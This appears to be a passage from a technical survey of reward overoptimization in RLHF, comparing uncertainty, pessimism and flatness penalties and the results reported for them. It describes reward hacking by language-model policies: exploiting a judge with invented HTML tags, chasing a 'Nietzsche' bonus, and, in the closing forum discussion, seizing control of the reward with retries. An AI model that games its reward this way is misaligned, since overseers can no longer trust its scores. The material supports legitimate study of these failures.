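Suppose the features φ of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance S. The true reward is θ*ᵀφ and the proxy is θ̂ᵀφ. With KL coefficient τ, the best policy reweights responses by exp(θ̂ᵀφ/τ). Multiplying a normal density by this factor moves its mean and leaves its covariance unchanged, so the optimized policy has mean features

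Sθ̂/τ.

On average, the policy's proxy reward is θ̂ᵀSθ̂/τ and its true reward is θ*ᵀSθ̂/τ. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error in the weights. The proxy then overstates the true reward by

ΔᵀSθ*/τ + ΔᵀSΔ/τ.

The term with a single Δ averages to zero over possible sets of labels, since the errors are as likely to be positive as negative. A shift that did not depend on the errors would produce only a term of this kind. The term with Δ twice arises because the same error both moves the policy and inflates the score of the responses it moves towards. The covariance of Δ is I_S⁻¹/n, so the average overstatement is

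tr(S I_S⁻¹) / (nτ).

This formula resembles the one for the excess loss under a shift, with S/τ in place of half the deployment curvature. In the table, S is the identity matrix, n is 10,000, and the starting training curvature is the same as in the earlier two-parameter example.

| Training eigenvalues | Overstatement at τ = 0.1 | Overstatement at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.002 | 0.505 | 1.010 |
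| 0.2 and 0.02 | 0.055 | 0.110 |
| 2 and 0.002 | 0.501 | 1.001 |

Raising the small eigenvalue tenfold removes nearly 90% of the overstatement, while raising the large one tenfold removes less than 1%. A developer can't remove all of the overstatement by raising eigenvalues. If the labelled pairs are random draws from the starting policy, I_S is at most S/2, so the overstatement is at least 2d/(nτ) for d features and n labels. With 4,096 features, 100,000 labels and τ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.82 points.

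But in this example the expected true reward keeps rising as τ falls, instead of collapsing. It equals θ*ᵀSθ*/τ, the same as for a policy trained on the true reward at the same τ. The errors in the learned reward instead increase the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. If both true weights are 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the average true reward is 5, the average proxy reward is 5.5, and the average KL divergence is 27.5 nats. A policy trained on the true reward would reach the same average true reward with a divergence of 25 nats.

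For any one set of labels, the gain in true reward equals √2 · D times the true reward's standard deviation under the starting policy, times its correlation with the proxy. The gain is linear in D, so the true reward cannot rise first and fall later. With very unlucky labels, the correlation is negative and the true reward falls from the start.

### What makes the true reward collapse

Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy then divides the gain between reward and noise in proportion to their variances, so the true reward still rises with the proxy. They therefore attribute most of the collapse to responses unlike the training data, where the proxy and the true reward no longer have the same relationship. Their example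 is a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then favours answers far longer than those for which this is true.

A small change to the linear example reproduces the collapse. Let x be a single feature, such as length, with a standard normal distribution under the starting policy. The true reward is x − 0.1x², and the reward model, which is linear, has learned the proxy x. This is about the slope that it would fit to comparisons of ordinary responses. Optimization moves the mean of x to m = 1/τ, at a divergence of m²/2. The true reward then changes by m − 0.1m², or in terms of D,

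D(1.41 − 0.2D).

This is the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. The true reward peaks at 12.5 nats, where it has risen by 2.5 points and the proxy reward has risen by 5. At 50 nats, the true gain is zero and the proxy gain is 10. The agreement is only suggestive, because the example describes a policy trained with a KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula for reinforcement learning.

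More labels on ordinary responses would make the estimate of the slope more precise without changing β. The peak lies five standard deviations from the starting mean, so 100,000 comparisons would probably not include any response beyond it. Adding x² to the features would solve the problem, but a developer would have to know that the model lacks this term.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons from the policy as it changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the optimization into k rounds of this adds βD log k to the final gold reward. They assume that α and β stay the same across rounds, but did not test this. In their formula, the new rounds offset part of the loss from β but do not change α, which reflects ordinary noise in the proxy.

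### Pessimistic estimates

If the developer cannot collect more labels, inverse curvature can at least indicate where the proxy is least reliable. Zhu and colleagues use it to make the policy cautious. For every policy they compute the lowest value that is plausible given the labels, and they choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest. If a policy has mean features φ̄, its pessimistic value is

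(φ̄ − v)ᵀθ̂ − c √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ̄ − v)),

where v is the feature vector of some baseline, M is the total information and c sets the degree of caution. The square root is the standard error of the policy's estimated advantage over the baseline. Zhu and colleagues leave the factor s(1 − s) out of M and allow for its smallest possible value in c, which makes the penalty larger than it needs to be for evenly matched pairs.

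Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty depends on the direction. Suppose the estimated weights are 0.5 and 0.3, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.22 as in the first row of the table above. At τ = 0.1, ordinary training moves the mean features to 5 and 3. Subtracting one standard error from each weight moves them to 4.8 and 0.8. To keep feature 2 at 0.8 with the KL penalty alone, the developer would have to raise τ to 0.39, which would limit feature 1 to 1.3.

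Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy relative to the baseline. Coverage of bad responses does not matter, since penalizing a bad response does no harm. They also prove that no method can improve on this worst-case loss by more than a constant factor. In their example with four responses, a policy that maximizes the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 points on average, regardless of the number of labels n, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

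The baseline matters more than the formula suggests. Take the earlier dataset of 999 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one of a₂ with a₃. Suppose the lone annotator chose the wrong response, and the fitted weights are 1 on feature 1 and 0.1 on feature 2. With c = 1, the scores are:

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Pessimistic score, baseline a₃ | Pessimistic score, baseline a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
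| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.2 | 0.04 |
| a₂ | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.3 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | −3.2 |

Pessimism corrects the mistake and picks a₄ when the baseline is a₃, but it picks a₁ when the baseline is a₂, because the data hardly show how a₄ compares with a₂. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline, which in this dataset is a₂'s. Pessimism keeps a policy close to options the data cover well, so it works well only if at least one of those options is good.

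Zhu and colleagues note that the method may not be directly usable with a neural network, and that penalties that keep the policy near its starting point serve a similar purpose. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) also trains the policy against an adversarially chosen reward. In practice, this amounts to adding a second objective of imitating good responses, such as the preferred ones in the dataset.

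### Penalties from inverse curvature

A Laplace approximation extends the idea to neural networks. It treats the uncertainty about the parameters as a normal distribution centred on the fitted values, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the total curvature, including the curvature λ of the penalty on large weights. If g is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to the parameters, the variance of that reward is

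Λ = gᵀ (H_total + λI)⁻¹ g.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) apply this to the low-rank matrices they train during fine-tuning. They subtract a multiple of either Λ or √Λ from each response's reward. Their proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 12,500 responses and picked the one with the highest penalized reward. Without a penalty, the gold reward began to fall at high divergence, and both penalties improved it considerably. They also report that the method achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

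They also show how bad a fully overoptimized policy can be. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, the policy repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this response 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates reward uncertainty using only the last layer. The uncertainty for a response with features φ is proportional to √(φᵀM_D⁻¹φ), where M_D is the sum of φφᵀ over all the responses in the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. M_D only needs to be inverted once, after which calculating the uncertainty takes little compute for each response the policy generates.

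They logged responses during training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. The uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less closely, especially on summaries, where it did not rise steadily as the gap grew.

Their training method, AdvPO, penalizes uncertainty in the policy's average reward instead of in the reward of each response. Suppose half the policy's responses have a feature value of 1 and the other half −1, and the weight on that feature is uncertain. A penalty on each response would lower every score. AdvPO applies no penalty, because an error in the weight would raise half the rewards and lower the other half by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. The method also measures reward relative to a set of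 reference responses, which have the same role as the baseline v.

For the final comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the proxies on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human annotators judged the results. These are the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the method named first:

| Comparison | Assistant conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
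| Penalty on each response vs ensemble of three | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31 | 64 / 8 / 26 |
| AdvPO vs PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |

The reference responses account for much of AdvPO's gain on summaries. AdvPO leads PPO by 57 percentage points, but by only 16 when PPO uses the same references.

M_D also differs from the curvature of the loss because it adds up the features of single responses, while the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' features. In the earlier example where annotators compared only responses in the same language, M_D could contain many French responses. Zhang and colleagues' measure would then treat the weight on "written in French" as well known, although the comparisons contain no information about it. The Laplace approximation would assign that weight its full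 prior uncertainty. However, if the reward model has memorized its labels, s(1 − s) is close to zero, and nearly every response looks uncertain under the Laplace approximation.

The same estimates can guide labelling. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a reward model, a layer with about 512 parameters, and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which comparisons people label.

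### When the features miss what matters

All these penalties are based on uncertainty about the weights, so they leave out any error in the reward that would remain even with the right weights. In the example with x − 0.1x², each label carries about 0.2 units of information about the slope, so the slope's standard error is about 0.02 after 10,000 labels. At the true reward's peak, x = 5, the standard error of the proxy reward is 0.11, but the proxy is too high by 2.5, so a penalty of one or two standard errors would hardly slow the policy down.

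The extreme case is two responses of different quality with identical features. Every setting of the weights gives them the same reward, so the estimated gap and its variance are both zero. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this is a general cause of reward hacking. Because a single score has to summarize many qualities, a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score. Optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce.

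Sometimes the features do contain the distinction, but the last layer gives it the wrong weight. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) collected 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, many of them about law and compliance. In the legal pairs, the two answers had the same structure and nearly the same length. Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. For each model, *HARVE* took the pairs it had ranked incorrectly, averaged the differences in last-layer features, and removed those directions from the last layer's weights. Accuracy on the targeted types of flaw rose by an average of 21 percentage points without retraining.

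The experiment does not show whether inverse curvature would have flagged these directions. If annotators tended to prefer confident answers without caveats, the labels would have produced a precise but wrong weight, and more such labels would have reduced the penalty on it.

### Ensembles

Disagreement among several reward models is a more direct measure of uncertainty and does not require the Hessian. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five rewards by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they swapped 25% of the labels to match the rate at which annotators disagree.

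Best-of-n sampling did not overoptimize when it used the lowest reward or the variance penalty, even at 12,500 samples. It did overoptimize when it used the plain average and the labels were noisy. All three methods improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final reward. This fits the two-feature calculation above, in which a KL penalty strong enough to limit movement in the uncertain direction also slows progress in the well-known one.

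Ensemble disagreement can miss the uncertainty that inverse curvature measures. For a linear reward on fixed features with a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so five runs on the same labels all reach the same estimate. That estimate can still be far from the truth because of chance in the labels, and M⁻¹ measures this uncertainty. This may be why ensembles that varied only the last layer brought limited improvement in earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite. When developers fine-tune the whole network, the runs can end at different points, probably furthest apart along weakly determined directions, so their disagreement is more informative.

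Neither method detects an error that every training run shares. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles, including some whose members were pretrained separately. According to Yang and colleagues, those tests showed that a policy could still overoptimize all the members at once. Combining the methods does help with the errors that each can detect. In Yang and colleagues' best-of-n tests, an ensemble with Laplace penalties did better than the ensemble alone.

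### What each view predicts as pressure grows

Experimental design predicts that the gap between proxy and true reward widens in proportion to 1/τ, mostly along the directions with the lowest training eigenvalues, and that labels aimed at those directions narrow it. It also predicts that the true reward keeps rising. These predictions roughly match the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves but fail after the peak, where the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues also found that more labels reduced overoptimization, which suggests that more data can prevent part of the decline. However, the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues measured suggests that ordinary comparisons are an inefficient way to do this.

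If the argument for flat minima holds, a flatter reward model should withstand more optimization, but the theory behind the argument covers only mild shifts in distribution. Zou and colleagues' bound for shifted data guarantees nothing once the distance between the two distributions reaches 1. With normally distributed features and sufficiently fine cells, an optimized policy reaches that distance at a divergence of about 0.9 nats. Best-of-n sampling passes it at around n = 6, long before the true reward usually peaks.

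The two views also imply different ways to use a reward model. Suppose two models fit the same comparisons equally well, and their rewards for the policy's responses are equally sensitive to parameter changes. A Laplace penalty is then larger for the model with the flatter training loss, so a developer using that penalty would optimize against the flatter model more cautiously. A developer who accepts the argument for flat minima would trust that model more. None of these experiments varied the flatness of the reward model's loss, so they cannot show which approach is better.

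## Sharp peaks in the reward and reward hacking

Those experiments did not deliberately change the flatness of the reward model's loss, but other researchers have changed how a policy responds to sharpness on the other two surfaces. They steer the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward surface, or towards flat optima of the policy objective, where small changes to the policy's parameters reduce proxy reward only slightly. Both approaches have reduced reward hacking in experiments.

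That is not a reason to prefer a flat training loss for the reward model. As shown earlier, doubling every reward can flatten that loss, but it also doubles every slope of the reward surface and of the expected proxy reward.

### Sharp pairs as signs of error

If two responses are almost the same and people would judge them about equally good, a reward model that scores one far above the other must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues base their argument on such sharp pairs. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses would take new comparisons, so they look instead for a measurable property of the policy.

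Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by at most Lδ whenever the responses are within a distance δ of each other. Call such a pair sharp if its proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If the policy produces sharp pairs with probability P, the reward model's excess Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses is at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

For example, if K is 2, Lδ is 0.5, and a tenth of the policy's pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

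The link to flat optima comes from a result that Lee and Yoon published in 2025. They showed that if small changes to a policy's parameters don't lower its expected reward, small changes to its actions don't either. Ackermann and colleagues allow the reward to fall slightly. They assume that the policy chooses a response by adding normally distributed noise Z to a mean response, and that changing the parameters can move this mean in any direction. They also assume that the slope of the reward surface changes by at most β per unit of distance. If moving the mean by up to D lowers the expected proxy reward by at most L̂, the slope at the mean is at most

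G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β · E|Z|.

In a sharp pair, the reward has a slope of at least K/δ somewhere between the two responses. If K/δ is larger than G, at least one of the responses must therefore lie further than r = (K/δ − G)/β from the mean. The probability of a sharp pair is then at most twice the probability that |Z| exceeds r.

In one example, responses vary along a single dimension, with β = 1, D = 0.2, a noise standard deviation of 0.2 and K/δ = 1. Up to 46% of pairs could be sharp if L̂ is 0.1, but at most 0.3% if L̂ is 0.02.

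This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because for a single prompt the slope of the expected reward is zero at any exact maximum, sharp or flat, so L̂ adds no information there. Flatness can lower the bound only if training stops short of the maximum or the policy has to compromise between prompts. Otherwise the bound depends on β and the amount of noise, and β is a property of the reward surface, so changing the policy can't alter it.

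The two results together also don't guarantee accuracy. Flatness limits how many pairs can be sharp, but sharp pairs set only a lower limit on the loss, so having few of them doesn't ensure that the loss is low. A reward model that scores every response zero has no sharp pairs, yet it cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they address only the errors that come from sharp peaks.

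For language, one must also define the distance between responses. They suggest measuring it in a language model's internal representation, where responses with similar meanings should lie close together. But in mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, and they concede that the true reward may not change gradually in such cases.

### Penalizing the gradient

To find flat optima, Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty from the expected proxy reward, equal to γ times the squared length of the policy objective's gradient. The gradient is zero at an exact optimum, whether it is sharp or flat. But training uses sampled responses, so the policy keeps moving around the optimum. At a distance t from the optimum along a direction with curvature λ, the gradient's length is about λt, so the penalty is about γλ²t². At the same distance, a peak ten times as sharp therefore has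 a hundred times the penalty.

Differentiating this penalty directly would require second derivatives. The paper approximates them with two ordinary gradients of the policy's loss, which is minus the objective:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current parameters on a batch of responses.
2. Move the parameters a short way uphill, by εg₁.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ there, using the same responses.
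4. Go back to the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the update was g₂. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), except that the uphill step shrinks with the gradient instead of having a fixed length.

The extra gradient adds little time, because generating the responses takes up most of each step. In one set of runs, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. Strictly, the policy should generate new responses after the uphill move. In a single-run comparison, new responses gave a best win rate of 53.0%, compared with 58.4% for the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier gradient estimates.

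### Results with reward models, rules and judges

They trained Qwen 2.5 language models with a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. On AlpacaFarm, which contains general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and judged the finished policies against reference responses. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the reward came either from a fixed rule or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows win rates for AlpacaFarm and the percentage of correct answers for GSM8K.

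| Task and source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
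| GSM8K, language model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The language model judge was the easiest to exploit. Without a penalty, the larger policy ended up solving almost none of the problems. The smaller one learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and its gradient grew as the hacking began. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage, but the larger policy still did worse than it had with the rule and no penalty.

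Some of the comparisons give the gradient penalty an advantage. Its runs used a higher learning rate, which had worked best for it. In the GSM8K experiments, nobody tuned the strength of the KL penalty, so a different strength might have reached more than 55.5%. The 3B result on AlpacaFarm comes from one run per setting. The same model was both labeller and judge, so the result doesn't show what people would have preferred.

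The gradient penalty didn't always perform best. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm process for the 1.5B model, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. With the most accurate of the three reward models, the gradient penalty reached 40.2%, while a method that periodically resets the KL penalty reached 42.4%. This fits their explanation, since a more accurate reward model leaves less reward hacking to prevent.

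The most direct evidence about accuracy comes from an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, where a larger reward model supplied the true preferences. With a strong gradient penalty, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses fell below its starting value, which did not happen with a KL penalty. The proxy may have become more accurate on these responses, as the theory predicts. But the loss also falls if the policy generates pairs of responses that differ more clearly in quality, and the theory concerns only the excess loss.

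### Resetting the reference policy

Reference resets replace the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals, here usually every 200 steps. Liu and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for training on reasoning tasks, to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward.

Ackermann and colleagues compared five rounds of training with resets at a penalty of 0.3 to a single run at 0.06 on Reddit summaries. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was much higher with resets. Under the formula for the best policy, both settings should lead to the same policy. Each complete round multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/τ), so k rounds multiply them by exp(kr/τ), as would a single run with a penalty of τ/k.

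Resets raised the win rate of a 1B Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two of the three other models, but the third, a 1.5B Qwen model, scored 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to flatness. In a run they tracked closely, the gradient jumped after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the policy objective and the proxy's loss fell together.

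But three quantities can fall together without one causing the others. An appendix to the paper gives a simpler reason for the gains, which is that each reset keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round. Gradually weakening an ordinary KL penalty doesn't do this, and helped less.

### Sharp rewards for images

The distance problem is smaller for images, because one can change every pixel by a tiny amount. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* measures how far the reward drops when an image changes slightly in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. The paper tracked this sharpness while training the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the reward model HPSv2. Images with higher sharpness tended to score lower on two other reward models, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward.

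These correlations compare different points in training. If sharpness rises and quality falls as training goes on, the two will correlate even if sharpness doesn't lower quality. The preference measures were themselves reward models, which may share some of HPSv2's errors.

The proposed method trains the generator on the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood instead of the reward of the image itself. It changes the image slightly for the worse, and it also changes the generator's parameters slightly for the worse, as SAM does. The reward model stays as it is. These are the average scores with AlignProp, a method that trains the generator by following the reward's gradient back through the steps that produced the image:

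| Training | HPSv2.1 (the reward in training) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with the flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary training raised HPSv2.1 but lowered PickScore, which may be a mild case of reward hacking. Flattening raised all three scores, but it raised the reward used in training the most, so part of the benefit probably came from more effective optimization. If flattening had only stopped the generator from exploiting HPSv2, that reward would probably have risen less.

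The gains were much smaller with stronger training methods and newer generators. With a method called DRTune, changing only the parameters lowered both HPSv2.1 and PickScore slightly, and combining both changes raised PickScore by just 0.01. The paper also includes a comparison by 17 people, but describes it as too small for definitive conclusions.

### SAM applied to policies

Lee and Yoon had used SAM to train policies for continuous control tasks, such as simulated movement, where an action is a list of numbers. Flatter optima made the policies more robust to disturbances in their actions, surroundings and reward. This differs from resistance to reward hacking, because a policy that tolerates changes in its reward may still pursue the wrong reward.

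*Flat-RLVR* applies SAM to language models that solve mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. It aims to keep the policy's answers varied, because ordinary GRPO tends to reinforce solutions that the model already finds often and make rarer correct ones less likely. On five benchmarks, a 1.5B model trained with GRPO solved 15.6% of problems on a single attempt and 64.8% at least once in 256 attempts. With SAM added at regular intervals, it solved 15.2% and 67.3%. The uncertainty intervals overlap, but training also left the model unable to solve some problems that the original model could solve. Averaged over the benchmarks, these made up 6.3% of all problems after ordinary GRPO and 2.8% after GRPO with SAM.

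The policy objective was flatter after training with SAM. Small random changes to the parameters raised the loss by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.44 after ordinary training. But the program's check of the final answer is close to the true reward, so the policy has little to exploit. The experiment shows that flat optima can preserve variety, but it does not show that they prevent reward hacking.

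### When a flat objective means slow learning

A flat policy objective can also be a problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that a policy learns slowly if its likely responses receive nearly equal rewards, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

The simplest policy has one parameter θ and chooses the better of two responses with probability p = σ(θ). If the reward gap is Δr, the slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p)Δr, and the variance of the reward under the policy is p(1 − p)(Δr)². At p = 0.5, shrinking the gap from 2 to 0.02 reduces the slope from 0.5 to 0.005 and the variance from 1 to 0.0001. The ranking of the responses stays the same, but without a KL penalty the policy takes 100 times as long to change by the same amount.

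For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance 10,000-fold raises this minimum about 22-fold. They prove the bound by showing that low variance makes the gradient small at the start of training and keeps it from growing quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink with the variance too.

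They also prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher reward than everything else, so the policy soon learns to produce it. The accurate model gives the likely responses almost the same reward. The proof assumes that every possible response has its own parameter and that gradients are exact, neither of which is true of a real language model.

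Their experiments used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of responses and made another by compressing ArmoRM's reward gaps without changing its rankings. They brought all the rewards to a common scale and used each to train a 2.8B Pythia model. The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five proxies, and the true reward rose more slowly with it than with less accurate proxies. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

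For about the first two passes, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall because of reward hacking. With accurate reward models, the policy usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

### How both results can hold

Razin and colleagues compare all the responses that a policy is likely to give, while Ackermann and colleagues worry about large gaps between responses that are almost the same. A reward can separate good responses from bad ones without separating paraphrases. Suppose a policy starts with four equally likely responses, two wordings of a good answer and two of a bad one:

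| Reward | Good answer, two wordings | Bad answer, two wordings | Variance | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faint | 0.01 and 0.01 | −0.01 and −0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Erratic | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 | 2 |

A model trained on the faint reward learns slowly, even though that reward ranks the answers correctly. With the erratic reward, the model learns quickly, but it learns a choice of wording. Only the clear reward avoids both problems. High variance alone therefore isn't enough, and Razin and colleagues found the same with publicly available reward models. The reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training on it produced the largest gain in its own reward but not in true reward.

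The two results also concern different stages of training. A policy needs a steep objective at the start to improve, but a flat one may be better at the end. Ackermann and colleagues' runs with resets fit this pattern, since the gradient was large while the reward was rising and small afterwards. Their gradient penalty also did not slow learning in practice. In all three repetitions with the 1.5B model, the runs with the gradient penalty reached their best result sooner than those with the KL penalty, although the higher learning rate may have helped.

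A small gradient may mean that the policy has reached a broad optimum, or that the reward barely distinguishes between the policy's responses. Scaling down all the rewards also shrinks the gradient, but doesn't correct any errors in how they rank responses. A developer who uses the gradient to detect reward hacking would therefore need to keep the reward's scale fixed and check that the policy is still improving.

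### Reward hacks that are broad and flat

The case for flat optima depends on reward errors being narrow. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy may have maxima that are flat but wrong, in which case their penalty could cause reward hacking and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no proxy with such maxima.

The earlier example of response length shows how the gradient penalty can fail to prevent an error. The true reward is x − 0.1x², while the proxy is x. The proxy has a slope of 1 everywhere, so no pair of responses is sharp. Each unit increase in the policy's mean length raises the expected proxy reward by one, so the gradient penalty is the same at every length. It therefore does nothing to stop the policy from going past x = 5, where the true reward begins to fall.

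The problem could be worse if the proxy levelled off for very long responses, because the gradient would shrink as responses grew and the penalty would push the policy towards even longer ones. Real reward models might have errors of this kind. Wu's reward models relied more on length as their labels got worse, and a preference for length affects all responses, not just a few unusual ones.

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a forum post, starts from the same intuition as Ackermann and colleagues. It argues that fluent, relevant text depends on many words, so a policy that gains a lot of reward by changing how often it uses a few of them is probably exploiting an error. Its training method compares the most probable next word with a randomly sampled one, and makes the most probable word less likely if it is expected to earn far more reward.

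The main experiment trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, with a reward for positive sentiment. Ordinary text could earn about 0.5 at most, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" earned 1. After ordinary training, 85% of the texts contained the word, compared with 26% after training with the new method. The two groups of 50 policies did about equally well on sentiment without the bonus.

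The post also tests for sharpness in the policy objective by moving the parameters along the Hessian's top eigenvector. Close to the optimum, the curvature was similar for policies that had learned to exploit the bonus and policies trained without one. A difference appeared only with larger changes, where the objective looked like a mountain around the hacking policies and low hills around the others. The difference was clearest when only the last layer changed. The bonus had no upper limit in this test, so larger rewards may explain part of the mountain's height. The similar curvature close to the optimum suggests that the Hessian alone would not have been enough to identify the hacking policies.

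One commenter compares cheating in a mathematics test with doing the work. A tired student who does the work scores 60% instead of 80%, but a tired cheat gets caught and scores zero, so cheating is the sharp strategy. However, a student far cleverer than the teacher could make mistakes while cheating and still get away with it. The commenter also gives the example of landing a plane on an aircraft carrier. A pilot who needs ten seconds to react cannot correct a late mistake, but one who reacts in a tenth of a second can, so landing is no longer a sharp strategy for the faster pilot.

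The post's author replies that the errors in a reward function don't depend on how intelligent the policy is. The commenter answers that quicker reactions change which strategies are sharp, and that a policy that can search more widely is more likely to find one of the rare hacks that aren't sharp.

Another commenter doubts that harmful plans are generally precise and good ones tolerant of error, because some real problems have only complicated, fragile solutions and there may be simple, reliable ways to seize control of the reward. A defender of the method calls it "a heuristic, not a proof". The author still expects seizing the reward to be a sharp peak, because if it takes five correct actions in a row, a policy that gets the last one wrong earns far less. The commenter suspects that penalizing sharpness would instead produce a policy that carries out the same hack and corrects its own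 mistakes.

If a harmful plan needs five actions and each fails independently 10% of the time, the plan works 59% of the time. At a failure rate of 20%, it works only 33% of the time. If the policy can retry each failed action once, those success rates rise to 95% and 82%. The plan with retries is just as harmful, but the same increase in mistakes reduces its reward by about half as much, so a method that favours flat optima would be more likely to select it.

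None of these experiments included a reward with a known broad, flat error. Commenters said the forum experiment matched the method too closely, since it had a single word to avoid and the method penalizes one word at a time. One suggested using a proxy and a separate true reward, as Gao and colleagues did. A proxy with a built-in preference for long responses would test the objection more directly, because the gradient penalty should then do little to stop the true reward from falling.
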